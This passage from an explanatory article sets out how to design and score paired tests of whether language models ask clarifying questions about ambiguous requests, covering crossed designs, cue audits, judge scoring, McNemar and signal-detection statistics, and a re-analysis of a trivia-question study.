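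The pairs are closely matched, but Davila and colleagues gave the models only the ambiguous versions. Each model had to declare the instruction clear or propose one clarifying question. Gemma 2 9B detected ambiguity in 80.0% of cases, Mistral 7B in 28.3% and Llama 3 8B in 13.3%. The test did not measure how often each model asks about clear instructions, so Gemma could have scored highest because it is better at noticing ambiguity or because it calls most instructions ambiguous.

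Running the clear versions would settle that point, but it wouldn't show whether a model works out the possible numbers of blocks or has learned to ask about "a few". Changing "two" to "a few" makes the number uncertain and adds a vague phrase at the same time, so either kind of model would show a large pair difference.

The colour substitutions have the reverse problem, because their wording is unusual but has only one reasonable reading. A "crimson" block on this table can only be a red one. Gemma succeeded on 70% of the instructions with altered colours or nouns, and some of those successes may be needless questions. These instructions would be more useful as unambiguous versions that contain a surface cue.

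To separate the wording from the ambiguity, the experimenter could tell the model in every prompt that "a few" means two. "Put a few red blocks on the green bowl" and "Put two red blocks on the green bowl" then mean the same thing. Adding a second green bowl makes either instruction ambiguous. If the model still asks more often with "a few" than with "two", the wording itself is having an effect. The experimenter should also check that the model moves exactly two blocks when it acts, since otherwise it may have ignored the definition.

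*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) comes fairly close to this approach, because it varied both the wording of instructions and the number of pieces they could refer to. Models held back from acting more often as the wording became more ambiguous, but not as the number of possible pieces grew. This would be expected if the models were reacting to wording. However, the more ambiguous wording also created real ambiguity, and a model can hold back without asking a question.

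### Four prompts about Anna

The two-Annas example needs only one addition to become a crossed design. The request is either "Send the draft to Anna" or "I'm not sure this is the best way to ask, but send the draft to Anna". The preface expresses doubt about the phrasing, and nothing in it concerns the recipient. Each request appears once with two Annas in the contact list and once with one Anna and one Maria. Suppose a model asks at these rates:

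| Contact list | Plain request | With hedging preface |
|---|---|---|
| Two Annas | *a* = 60% | *b* = 80% |
| One Anna, one Maria | *c* = 5% | *d* = 15% |

The ambiguity effect is the average of the two pair differences, one for each wording:

[(*a* − *c*) + (*b* − *d*)] / 2 = (55 + 65) / 2 = 60 points.

The cue effect is the average change when the preface is added to the same contact list:

[(*b* − *a*) + (*d* − *c*)] / 2 = (20 + 10) / 2 = 15 points.

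The interaction is the amount by which the preface changes the pair difference:

(*b* − *d*) − (*a* − *c*) = 65 − 55 = 10 points.

This model reacts mainly to the second Anna and somewhat to the hedge. A model that reacted only to the hedge would have a large cue effect and no ambiguity effect. A model that asked clarifying questions at the same rate for every prompt would have neither effect.

With the same numbers, a test that hedges only the ambiguous requests gives a pair difference of *b* − *c*, or 75 points, which is the ambiguity effect plus the cue effect. If the test hedges only the clear requests, the difference is *a* − *d*, or 45 points, which is the ambiguity effect minus the cue effect. Neither test alone can isolate the 60-point ambiguity effect. The block-and-bowl pairs are like the first test, because the vague word appears only in the ambiguous version.

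Interactions are harder to interpret than the two main effects because they can depend on the scale used. In percentage points, the preface seems to matter more when there are two Annas. In odds (the chance of asking divided by the chance of not asking), it matters slightly more when there is one, raising the odds by a factor of about 3.4, compared with 2.7 when there are two. A rate already near 0% or 100% also can't move much closer to that limit. An interaction that depends on the choice of scale is weak evidence about how the model works.

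Su and Cardie's experiment has the same four-cell form, but its cue is retrieved passages and its questions are not matched in pairs. The passages suppressed clarifying questions more strongly when the original question was unambiguous. With passages present, most models almost never asked for clarification of unambiguous questions. The models rarely asked about ambiguous questions either, so the caution about scale applies to this apparently useful interaction.

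No published study seems to have varied hedging words and real ambiguity independently and measured how often models ask for clarification. The closest work on hedging, by Baek and colleagues, analysed existing conversations and did not vary the hedge while keeping the request the same. The effect of hedging alone on whether models ask is therefore unknown.

### Filler and paraphrases

The hedging preface also adds eleven words, so its effect might come from length. A third wording can test this: "It's Tuesday afternoon and I'm back at my desk now, so send the draft to Anna." This filler preface also has eleven words but expresses no doubt. If the model asks in 62% of cases with two Annas and 7% with one, the filler has raised the rate by 2 points on average, and the hedge accounts for the other 13 points of the cue effect. Several different fillers would be better than one, because any single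 sentence may have its own effect.

Paraphrasing can also change the wording while keeping the ambiguity. Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *Trick or Neat*, built a set of ambiguous sentences with altered versions that use synonyms, a different word order or random changes. They found that asking models directly did not reliably identify ambiguity, while simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity did much better, sometimes with more than 90% accuracy.

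Synonyms are risky when the ambiguity lies in a single word. Replacing "bank" with "lender" removes the riverbank meaning. The Anna prompts don't have this problem because their ambiguity lies in the contact list. "Forward the draft to Anna", "Anna should get the draft" and "Could you send Anna the draft?" are all ambiguous when the list has two Annas and clear when it has one. If the pair difference is large for one of these wordings and close to zero for another, the large difference depended on the wording.

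### Auditing the pairs with a cue-only classifier

An experiment can't cross every cue with ambiguity, so an audit helps find which cues matter in a given set of pairs. The experimenter trains a simple classifier to predict "ambiguous" or "clear" from surface features alone, such as word count, hedges, vague words, pronouns, question marks, politeness markers, topic, concreteness and perplexity. Half the prompts are ambiguous, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. If the classifier reliably scores higher than that on pairs it wasn't trained on, surface features partly predict the labels.

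Both members of a pair must stay together in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise a classifier may score far below chance, as Kamiński and colleagues' word-count classifier did on one collection.

The audit should also test whether the classifier can pick out the ambiguous member of each pair, because testing prompts one at a time can miss a cue that separates every pair. Suppose requests range from 5 to 50 words and every clear version is one word longer than its partner. Length then barely predicts whether a single prompt is ambiguous, but the shorter prompt in each pair is always the ambiguous one.

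Single words deserve a check of their own. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, use a *z*-statistic to find words that predict the right option in multiple-choice reading tests. For a word that occurs in *n* prompts, a share *p* of them ambiguous, the usual form is

*z* = (*p* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *n*),

where *p*₀ is the share expected if the word carries no information. For balanced pairs, *p*₀ is one half. If "some" occurs in 40 prompts and 30 of them are ambiguous, *z* is about 3.2, which would rarely happen by chance for a word chosen in advance. The threshold has to be higher when the audit covers thousands of words. In RACE, one of the collections that Shinoda and colleagues examined, "may" and "might" were among the seven words that best predicted the right option, so hedges can be strong cues even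 in a test that has nothing to do with ambiguity.

Pairs written by a language model still need an audit. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) repeated the SNLI experiment with sentences written by language models. Classifiers given only the second sentence of each pair again scored well above the baseline. Those trained on one model's sentences also worked well on sentences from other models, which suggests that the models produce similar cues.

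When the audit finds a cue, the experimenter can prune the pairs that contain it or add others to balance them. Pruning can create a new cue. Gururangan and colleagues note that if every false sentence with the word "no" is removed from SNLI, "no" remains mostly in the other two classes and becomes a cue for those. They suggest balancing the artefacts across labels instead. In the example with "some", that means writing 20 new pairs with "some" only in the clear version. Pairs with "some" in both versions dilute the imbalance but don't remove it. The experimenter has to rerun the audit after either change, because either can introduce new cues.

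A failed audit shows that a shortcut exists, but not that the tested model uses it. The SNLI models had been trained on SNLI and could learn its artefacts. A chatbot that has never seen the test pairs can only react to cues it learned elsewhere, so a quirk found only in those pairs may not affect its results. The risk is much greater for a model trained to ask clarifying questions on data from the same source as the test. Shinoda and colleagues found that the models they trained learned some shortcuts more readily than others. Countering the easily learned shortcuts took a smaller share of counterexamples in the training data, while adjusting that share was not enough to counter the harder ones. *HypoNLI* (2020) explores removing some of the biased examples from the training data and penalising a model during training for relying on the bias.

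The crossed design helps researchers judge how much a remaining cue matters. If eleven words of filler raise the clarification rate by 2 points, a one-word difference in length is very unlikely to explain a 55-point difference within a pair.

A classifier given only the request must score exactly 50% on the Anna pairs, because the two requests are identical. One that is also given the contact list can score 100% by checking for a repeated first name. Another clear version can test for that shortcut by keeping both Annas on the list and adding an earlier message that shows which one the user means.

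## How is the difference within pairs scored and measured?

The difference within a pair is only as accurate as the labels used to calculate it. A person or program decides whether each reply contains a clarifying question, and many replies are borderline. For example, when the contact list has two Annas, a model may send the draft to one and mention which one it assumed, or it may ask about something other than the recipient.

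### Phrase lists, judge models and human raters

The easiest method is to search replies for phrases that signal a clarification request. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity*, trained small models to request clarification of ambiguous factual questions. They counted a reply as a clarification request if it contained any phrase on a list that includes "ambiguous", "not clear", "not sure", "vague", "doubt" and "clarify". This suited one version of their method, which trained models on three stock replies that all contain phrases from the list, such as "Your question is ambiguous. Can you clarify your question?"

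The list handles other wordings poorly. For "Who won the US Open?", it would miss the clarifying question "Which event do you mean?" and count the answer "Without a doubt, Novak Djokovic". The untrained models scored zero at detecting ambiguity when the prompt simply told them to answer. They probably never asked for clarification, but a model that always asked, using words not on the list, could also have scored zero.

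A judge model can recognise a question in any wording, but its labels depend on its instructions. The table compares the phrase list with a judge asked only whether a reply contains a question. The replies are to the request "Send the draft to Anna", where two Annas are listed and there is only one draft.

| Reply | Phrase list | Simple judge | Asks about the recipient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which Anna should get it?" | No question | Question | Yes |
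| "Sent. Would you like me to draft a follow-up?" | No question | Question | No |
| "I'm not sure which Anna you meant, so I sent it to Anna Berg." | Question | No question | No |
| "Which draft do you mean?" | No question | Question | No |
| "Your request is ambiguous. Can you clarify it?" | Question | Question | No, too general |

Human raters can handle all five if their instructions cover them. Without a rule, they would probably disagree about a reply like "I've sent it to Anna Berg, but let me know if you meant Anna Cole", which acts on one reading and invites a correction.

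Raters can also agree on the wrong label. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on factual questions with and without a key detail. Two raters marked the replies as correct, incorrect or abstained, and they agreed on 92.5% of a shared sample (kappa 0.853). But some of that agreement came from both raters marking replies that only asked for the missing detail as incorrect answers, and the researchers later relabelled 247 replies.

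The raters did not see which model had written a reply, but they could tell from the request whether a detail was missing. Raters who expect a clarifying question may be quicker to see one. The Anna pair reduces this problem because the request is the same in both versions, although a reply that names two Annas still shows raters which version it answers.

Labelling responses with several categories is safer than scoring them yes or no. The labels could separate a question about the manipulated detail, any other question, an answer that states its assumption, a plain answer, and a refusal. Sadi and colleagues count refusals together with clarification requests, as does *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paired test of whether agents hold back when they should. That makes sense for studying restraint, but a refusal such as "I can't help with that" doesn't ask the user for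 any information.

Scoring an agent also depends on the order of its actions. An agent might email one Anna and then ask which Anna the user meant, and a judge that reads only the final message would count this as asking. Liu and colleagues therefore combine a judge model with an automatic check of the agent's tool calls. On tasks that change something, such as sending an email, the agent gets credit for holding back only if it has not taken the critical action.

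Empty replies also need a scoring rule. Sadi and colleagues got four replies that hit the length limit before producing any text, and counted them as abstentions. In a test of clarifying questions, an empty reply is neither a question nor an answer, so it is better to rerun the prompt or drop the whole pair, and to report how often replies were empty.

If a judge's error rates are the same for both versions of a pair, scoring errors change the measured difference in a predictable way. Suppose the judge catches a share *s* of the real clarifying questions and wrongly flags a share *e* of the other replies. If the true clarification rate is *r*, the measured rate is *sr* + *e*(1 − *r*). Subtracting the clear version's measured rate from the ambiguous version's gives the true difference multiplied by (*s* − *e*). With *s* = 95% and *e* = 5%, a true difference of 40 points is measured as 36.

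Answers that state an assumption can break this rule, because they mostly occur when a request is ambiguous. If a model never asks but states an assumption on 30% of ambiguous versions, a judge that counts these answers as questions will report a pair difference of up to 30 points. Sadi and colleagues found that 27 of 471 answers to questions with a missing detail (5.7%) stated an assumption or noted the gap, but they searched by matching text, so they may have missed some. The best check is to have people label a sample of replies from each version and to estimate *s* and *e* separately for each version.

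### Asking about the detail that changed

A question about the wrong detail is weak evidence that a model noticed the ambiguity. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents DiscoBench, a benchmark that takes this into account. It has 211 search questions, mainly in Chinese, that agents answer in several steps, or checkpoints, some of which the researchers made ambiguous. For example, one question refers to an award-winning game by the studio Pathea Games, but two of the studio's games have won awards.

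In DiscoBench, a true positive is a clarifying question that targets the ambiguity at an ambiguous checkpoint, such as asking which award the game won. Asking about something else counts as a false negative, the same as not asking. A model that replies "Can you tell me more?" to every short request would therefore get no credit, though it would get full credit if any question counted.

Two of the failures that Kim and colleagues report would count as successes under this scoring, because the replies contain a phrase from the list. When asked where *The Old Man and the Sea* was published, a model replied that the question was ambiguous and asked which book the title refers to, although the missing detail was the country. When asked who won the last Triple Crown of horse racing, a model said it was not sure about the question and requested "some more information".

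How often the two rules disagree seems to depend on the model and the task. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* scores irrelevant questions and wrong assumptions separately. The four models it tested made many wrong assumptions but asked very few irrelevant questions. In DiscoBench, the judge accepted 94.7% of Qwen3.6-Max's questions but only 78.6% of MiniMax-M2.7's. But Qwen asked only 0.07 questions per task, so a high acceptance rate doesn't mean that a model asks when it should.

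A model can also ask a sensible question that isn't about the ambiguity being tested. In *Asking but Missing* (2026), models had to list their questions before writing a program to query a table of data. They asked relevant questions, such as how to break ties or handle missing values, but did not ask about other unresolved decisions. If both versions of a pair leave the treatment of ties open, a question about ties doesn't show whether the model noticed the detail that the experimenter changed.

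DiscoBench's definition needs adjusting before it can be used to calculate a pair difference, because it counts only targeted questions at ambiguous checkpoints but treats any needless question at a clear checkpoint as a false positive. Under this rule, a model that asks "Which draft do you mean?" in reply to 20% of requests, whether there is one Anna or several, would score 0% on the ambiguous versions and 20% on the clear ones, a pair difference of −20 points. Counting only targeted questions in both versions gives a difference of zero, which is correct because the model's questions don't depend on the ambiguity. The rate of other questions is still worth reporting separately, because they take up the user's time.

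The target also has to make sense in both versions. "Asks about the recipient" does, but "asks the user to choose between two Annas" makes sense only in the version with two Annas. A model that checks every recipient out of habit might ask "Anna Berg or Anna Cole?" in that version and "To Anna Berg, right?" in the other. If only the first question counted, this habit would look like a response to ambiguity.

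Deciding whether a question targets the ambiguity relies more on the judge's discretion than detecting whether the model asked a question. In DiscoBench, Gemini 3 Flash both judges the agent's steps and plays the user who supplies the missing clue. If it wrongly accepts a vague question, the agent may get credit for the question and also receive the clue.

### Two hundred pairs

Suppose a model replies once to each version in 200 pairs, and the labels are correct. This table of invented numbers counts pairs, so each pair appears in exactly one of the four inner cells.

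| | Asks on the clear version | Doesn't ask on the clear version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks on the ambiguous version | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Doesn't ask on the ambiguous version | 4 | 126 | 130 |
| Total | 14 | 186 | 200 |

The clarification rate on ambiguous versions is 70/200, or 35%, and the false-ask rate is 14/200, or 7%, so the pair difference is 28 percentage points. The pairs where the model's behaviour changed give the same figure. The model asked only on the ambiguous version in 60 pairs and only on the unambiguous version in 4, and (60 − 4)/200 = 28%.

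McNemar's test checks whether a difference like this could easily be due to chance. It uses only the 64 pairs in which the model asked on one version and not the other. If ambiguity made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, so about 32 would have the question on the ambiguous version. The test statistic is

(60 − 4)² / (60 + 4) = 3,136 / 64 = 49.

If the two rates were equal, a value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so 49 is very strong evidence that they differ. When only a few pairs change, it is safer to calculate the probability exactly, as one would for the number of heads in a few coin tosses.

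The statistic doesn't measure how large the difference is. If the model had also left another 1,800 pairs unchanged, McNemar's statistic would still be 49, but the pair difference would be only 2.8 points. A report should therefore give the difference with a margin of error. The standard error of the pair difference is

√[60 + 4 − (60 − 4)²/200] / 200 ≈ 3.5 points,

which gives a 95% interval of roughly 21 to 35 points. Treating the two sets of prompts as unrelated would give a slightly wider interval, because it ignores the fact that some pairs draw questions in both versions.

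Liu and colleagues report *paired accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the agent behaves correctly in both versions. If asking on the ambiguous version and not on the clear one counts as correct, the example scores 60/200, or 30%. Usefully, a model that always asks and one that never asks both score zero. But a model that asks at random half the time scores 25%, even though its expected pair difference is zero. Paired accuracy also gives the four pairs in which the model asked only on the clear version the same score as pairs in which it asked on both or neither.

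### Sensitivity and readiness to ask

Models can differ both in how well they distinguish ambiguous prompts from clear ones and in how readily they ask clarifying questions. Signal detection theory measures these separately. It assumes that each prompt gives the model some amount of evidence of ambiguity, and that the model asks when the evidence passes a threshold. The theory can describe the pattern of replies even if the model contains no such threshold.

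The clarification rate on ambiguous versions is called the hit rate. The function *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. The two measures are

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-ask rate)

*c* = −[*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-ask rate)] / 2.

The sensitivity *d′* is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average evidence from ambiguous versions and the average from clear ones. The criterion *c* is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A positive *c* indicates a bias against asking, and a negative *c* indicates a bias toward it.

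In the table, Model A is the model from the 200-pair example. Its hit rate of 35% gives *z* = −0.385 and its false-ask rate of 7% gives *z* = −1.476, so *d′* is about 1.09 and *c* about 0.93. Model B asks on 90% of ambiguous versions and 80% of clear ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 35% | 90% |
| False-ask rate | 7% | 80% |
| Pair difference | 28 points | 10 points |
| *d′* | 1.09 | 0.44 |
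| *c* | 0.93 | −1.06 |
| F1 for detecting ambiguity | 0.49 | 0.67 |

Model B asks far more often but distinguishes less between ambiguous and clear questions. F1 wrongly ranks it higher, giving it the same score as a model that always asks. Kim and colleagues' experiments had a similar result. On a set of 500 ambiguous and 500 clear questions, Llama 2 7B had an F1 of 68.1 out of 100 when the prompt told it to flag ambiguity, but always asking would have scored 66.7. Kim and colleagues note this bias and report a separate score for answering the clear questions.

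With equal numbers of ambiguous and clear versions, accuracy equals one half plus half the pair difference, so it is 64% for Model A and 55% for Model B. It therefore adds no information to the pair difference. A model that never asks still scores 50%, as Qwen 3 Coder did in *Ambig-SWE* (2025), a test of coding agents.

Two models can also have similar accuracy but behave in opposite ways. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared two models on a benchmark that tests whether models can tell when to call a tool. Gemma 2 9B had a balanced accuracy of 0.65 and Phi-3.5-mini had 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have.

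The pair difference depends on the criterion. If Model A kept its *d′* of 1.09 but had a criterion of zero, it would ask on 71% of ambiguous versions and 29% of clear ones, a difference of 41 points. With a criterion of 2, the rates would be about 7% and 0.5%, a difference of 7 points. A model with a larger pair difference therefore isn't necessarily better at recognising ambiguity.

The same caution applies to instructions that encourage a model to ask. When Tao and colleagues warned agents in the prompt about possible ambiguity, the average F1 for detecting it rose from 45.3% to 64.9% across ten models. A greater readiness to ask could produce a gain of this size with no change in sensitivity. For Model A, moving the criterion from 0.93 to zero would raise F1 from 0.49 to 0.71. The hit and false-ask rates under both prompts would show whether the gain came from greater sensitivity or greater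 readiness to ask.

A model's criterion also depends on the prompt. *Represented but misread* (2026), which studied a different kind of judgement, tried to change models' response bias in several ways. In the 14 comparisons where responses were not already near a limit, the criterion shifted reliably every time, while *d′* did so only three times. So it would be misleading to call a model "reluctant to ask" without reporting the system prompt and any instructions about clarification.

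Criteria from different benchmarks also can't be compared directly. Dong and colleagues note that the midpoint depends on the mix of examples, so a model may have a different *c* on a set of obvious ambiguities than on a set of subtle ones. They avoid this by using a fixed rule to give each question a graded score, such as how much closer a humidifier would bring a room to its normal state. A graded version of the Anna test could vary how often the user had previously written to each Anna, from equally often to almost always the same one. The point at which each model starts asking would then be comparable across models.

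The simple formula for *d′* assumes that the evidence varies equally for ambiguous and clear versions. This may be wrong, since some ambiguities are glaring and others are subtle. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version of the theory that allows unequal variation, but estimating that version requires more than one hit rate and one false-ask rate. An experimenter could get more of each by running the same pairs under several instructions that encourage asking to different degrees. Together, the rates show whether a single *d′* fits.

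A more practical problem is that *z* is infinite at rates of 0% and 100%. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), a study of refusals, uses a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number of positive responses and 1 to the number of prompts before calculating each rate. With this correction, a model's sensitivity can seem to improve just because the test is longer. If a model asks on 35% of ambiguous versions and never on clear ones, the corrected *d′* is about 1.6 with 20 pairs and 2.4 with 200. It is safer to report the raw counts as well.

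### Several models and uneven items

McNemar's test compares two versions for one model. When several models reply to the same pairs, their results are related, because some requests tend to draw questions from every model. A mixed-effects logistic regression can take this into account:

log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = β₀ + β₁ · *ambiguous* + *u*(item) + *v*(model).

Here *p* is the probability of asking, and *ambiguous* is 1 for the ambiguous version and 0 for the clear one. Each item is a pair, and *u*(item) raises or lowers the odds of asking for both versions. The term *v*(model) raises or lowers the odds for every prompt given to one model. The ambiguity effect is β₁, and *e*^β₁ is the factor by which ambiguity multiplies the odds of asking. For a crossed design, the experimenter adds one term for the surface cue and another for its interaction with ambiguity.

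Sadi and colleagues used a model of this form to study wrong answers. Removing a detail multiplied the odds of an error by 4.12 in the mixed model, but by only 1.69 when they pooled all the answers. They attribute the gap to how greatly their questions varied in difficulty. Because the two odds ratios can differ this much, readers need to know which one a study reports.

Averaging across pairs can make the odds ratio smaller than it is within each pair. Suppose a model asks a clarifying question on the clear version of one pair 9% of the time and on the clear version of another 91% of the time. If ambiguity multiplies the odds by four in both pairs, the rates rise to 28% and 98%. The average rate rises only from 50% to 63%, an odds ratio of about 1.7. In the 200-pair example, the pooled odds ratio is about 7.2, but comparing only versions of the same pair gives 60/4 = 15.

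The equation assumes that ambiguity has the same effect on the odds for every item and every model. If some ambiguities are much easier to notice than others, the analysis should let β₁ vary between items, or its margin of error may be too small. With only a handful of models, it also makes sense to report each one separately, because even five are too few to show how much language models in general vary.

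### Why pairs are the unit

A model can reply differently when it gets the same prompt twice, so one reply per version is a noisy measure. Liu and colleagues ran each task once per model. Sadi and colleagues also collected one reply per prompt, but set the sampling temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness. Their results describe models at that setting, but users often get replies at a different one. Replies from search agents can also vary with the pages they retrieve. Tao and colleagues note that their search service can return different pages on different days, and recommend testing all models within a short period and saving the search results.

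With several replies per version, the experimenter first calculates each version's clarification rate, then subtracts to get one difference per pair, and finally averages over the pairs. If there are *n* pairs and *k* replies per version, the standard error is

√(*B*²/*n* + *W*²/(*nk*)),

where *B* is the standard deviation of the true differences between pairs, and *W* is the random variation in a pair's difference when each version gets one reply. Extra replies shrink only the second term.

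Suppose *B* is 40 points and *W* is 30. Two hundred pairs with one reply per version give a standard error of 3.5 points. Twenty pairs with ten replies per version use the same number of replies but give a standard error of 9.2 points. More replies per version could not bring it below 8.9. Treating the replies from the twenty pairs as independent would understate the standard error.

The number of pairs needed depends on how often the model's behaviour changes between versions. If it changes in 20% of pairs, a test needs about 155 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 percentage points at the usual 5% significance threshold. Detecting a difference of 5 percentage points would take about 625 pairs.

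Pairs may not be independent of one another. Twenty pairs that use the sentence "Send the draft to Anna" with different names are close to being one item, because a model that handles one correctly will probably handle the others. *Outdated numeric values from Norwegian statutes and regulations* (2026), a paired comparison of models' legal knowledge, adjusted for this kind of clustering in its planning, which raised the smallest difference it could expect to detect from 3.32 to 4.42 points. Because precision improves with the square root of the sample size, making up for that loss would take about 77% more items. A test of clarifying questions would gain more from adding new kinds of request than from changing the names in an existing one.

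## Do models ask more often when a needed detail is deleted from a question?

In *CLAM*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022) made 200 pairs of clear and ambiguous questions by removing a needed detail from questions in TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with short answers. They replaced some names with pronouns, so "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" became "Where in England was she born?" They also made some phrases more general, so "Europe's largest silk producer" became "Europe's largest producer".

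The main model tested was text-davinci-002, an early GPT model. When the prompt said only that a user was talking to a question-answering bot, the model almost never asked a clarifying question about either version. When the prompt added that the bot asks about ambiguous or imprecise questions, the model asked about some of the ambiguous versions and almost none of the clear ones.

The model was much better at labelling questions as ambiguous after seeing five labelled examples. But both ambiguous examples contained a phrase with nothing to refer to ("this ocean" and "the multinational corporation"), and none of the three clear ones did. The model could have matched this pattern without working out what each question might mean.

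### 142 questions with and without a name

Sadi and colleagues made similar edits to 142 factual questions and tested much newer models. For example, they changed "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" to "Of which tribe was this chief?" The questions came from TriviaQA (59), the exam collection MMLU (49) and TruthfulQA (34), which covers popular misconceptions.

In May 2026, five open-weight models, which anyone can download, replied to both versions. The system prompt told them to answer "accurately and concisely" and didn't encourage them to ask questions. They still withheld an answer to 33.7% of the shortened questions, a figure that includes refusals as well as requests for the missing detail. They answered 98.3% of the full questions.

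The pair difference is therefore about 32 points. The published counts imply that, across 710 combinations of model and question, the model held back only on the shortened version in 229, only on the full version in 2, on both in 10 and on neither in 469. A split of 229 to 2 is not plausibly due to chance.

| Model | Held back on shortened questions | Wrong answers, full questions | Wrong answers, shortened questions |
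|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.1% | 41.7% | 60.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32.4% | 38.6% | 50.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 31.7% | 40.0% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 35.9% | 34.5% | 50.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 35.2% | 40.7% | 43.5% |
| All five | 33.7% | 39.1% | 52.0% |

The error rates in the table exclude replies in which a model didn't answer. In the 469 cases where a model answered both the full and the shortened question, shortening turned 97 right answers into wrong ones and 20 wrong answers into right ones. Most wrong answers contained no hedge, such as "I think", to warn users. Models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to shortened questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to full ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

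Each model asked for clarification on between 45 and 51 of the 142 shortened questions. The totals may be similar because every model asked about the same questions, though totals alone can't establish this. Sadi and colleagues treat all 710 replies as independent when they give a 95% interval of 30.3% to 37.2% for the clarification rate. If every model had asked about the same questions, there would in effect be only 142 observations, and the interval would widen to about 26% to 41%.

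Sadi and colleagues registered their hypotheses publicly before scoring any replies, but none was about how often models ask for clarification. The hypothesis about missing details predicted that models would be wrong at least 15 points more often on shortened specialist questions than on full general ones. The gap was 38 points, but the two sets contained different questions, so it reflects both the missing name and the difficulty of specialist subjects. The clarification rate is better evidence about missing names because it comes from matched pairs.

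### What the audit changed

The 33.7% figure depends entirely on relabelling that Sadi and colleagues did after scoring, because the raters had marked most replies that only asked for the missing detail as incorrect and a few as correct. Both raters marked all 19 such replies in their shared sample as incorrect.

To correct this, the researchers reviewed 468 replies worded like a request or refusal, using an AI assistant to flag those that might need relabelling. They relabelled 247 as abstentions, of which 238 were replies to shortened questions and 9 to full ones. Replies that offered a possible answer kept their original label, even if they also asked something.

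The final data have 239 abstentions on shortened questions, which matches the 238 relabelled replies plus one empty reply. So before the audit, no written reply to a shortened question counted as an abstention. With the original labels, the clarification rate would have been almost zero and the error rate on shortened questions as high as 68%. An earlier release of the study reported figures based on those labels.

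The correction looks right. One typical reply said it was unclear which team the user meant and asked for more context, which is not a wrong answer. Sadi and colleagues also published every label they changed, so others can check them. The review could still have missed requests that were worded unusually.

The relabelling is one of nine departures from the registered plan that Sadi and colleagues list. Four others affect how far to trust the clarification rate:

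- The scored replies come from a second round of collection, because the first used a draft file in which some of the "shortened" questions were unedited.
- Each rater scored about half of the replies instead of all of them, with 600 in common.
- The raters kept no record of how they resolved disagreements.
- The researchers did not run two planned tests, one that repeated questions to check consistency and one with 30 questions about matters more recent than the models' training data.

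The last of these matters because the models may have seen the TriviaQA questions during training and could sometimes fill in a missing name from memory. The other four departures concern the statistics or other parts of the study. The raters scored the confidence of the wording a second time, and the researchers replaced the unpaired tests in their original scripts with the registered mixed-effects models. They also dropped four failed replies from a safety test and measured how long some answers were instead of how complete they were.

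### Would "this chief" be enough?

A fixed rate of asking can't fully explain the 32-point difference, but a surface cue could. "Of which tribe was this chief?" has six words instead of ten, contains no name, and uses "this" with nothing for it to refer to. A model that had learned to ask for clarification when a question is short, or when "this" appears with no name nearby, would show the same kind of difference without detecting any ambiguity about which chief the user meant.

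The missing control would keep "this chief" but name the chief in an earlier sentence. Another prompt could name two chiefs from different tribes. The table lists predictions for three kinds of model.

| Prompt | Works out who is meant | Reacts to "this chief" | Reacts to the lack of a name |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original question, which names Geronimo | Answers | Answers | Answers |
| "Of which tribe was this chief?" | Asks | Asks | Asks |
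| "I'm reading about Geronimo. Of which tribe was this chief?" | Answers | Asks | Answers |
| "I'm reading about Geronimo and Sitting Bull. Of which tribe was this chief?" | Asks | Asks | Answers |

Sadi and colleagues tested only the first two prompts, on which all three kinds of model behave alike. The third prompt reveals whether a model reacts to the phrase "this chief", and the fourth reveals whether it only checks that the prompt contains a name. The added sentence also makes the third prompt ten words long, the same as the original question. A model that asks about short prompts would therefore probably stop asking on the third prompt, and also on the fourth, where a clarifying question is still needed. *It Depends* (Ellinger and Groh, 2025) comes closest to this control. It uses questions such as "Why can it fly?" after sentences that mention either one or two things that can fly.

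The existing results give some reason to doubt that a phrase like "this chief" is enough to make a model ask. The models answered two thirds of the shortened questions, so the phrase can't be enough if most of those questions contain one like it. The models may have asked mainly when the rest of the question gave too little information.

Sadi and colleagues note that some of the shortened questions still strongly constrain the answer. This seems to have been common, since by their counts, when a model answered the full question correctly and also attempted the shortened one, it was right again about 68% of the time. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses or memories of the original question. But if the remaining words point to a single answer, the shortened question isn't ambiguous, and the model should answer it.

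So 33.7% may understate how often the models ask when they need to. Excluding the 226 correct answers from the 710 replies to shortened questions leaves 484, and the models held back from answering in 239 of those, or 49%. This figure is rough, since excluding lucky guesses makes the models look better than they should.

The released data would allow a better test. People who haven't seen the models' replies could list the plausible answers to each shortened question. The test would then compare questions that are equally short and contain the same kind of phrase. If models ask for clarification more often when these questions have many plausible answers than when they have one, the wording alone would be a poor explanation for why models ask.

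Because of a flaw in the materials, even the full versions of 14 MMLU questions lacked needed information. They refer to answer options that the prompt left out, as in "Which of the following". The models still answered in 61 of 70 cases (87%), and 92% of those answers were wrong. They seem to have been less likely to ask about missing options than about a missing name, although the need was at least as great. This counterevidence is weak because there were only 14 questions, and some questions of this kind have a sensible answer even without the list.

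### Questions that people actually typed

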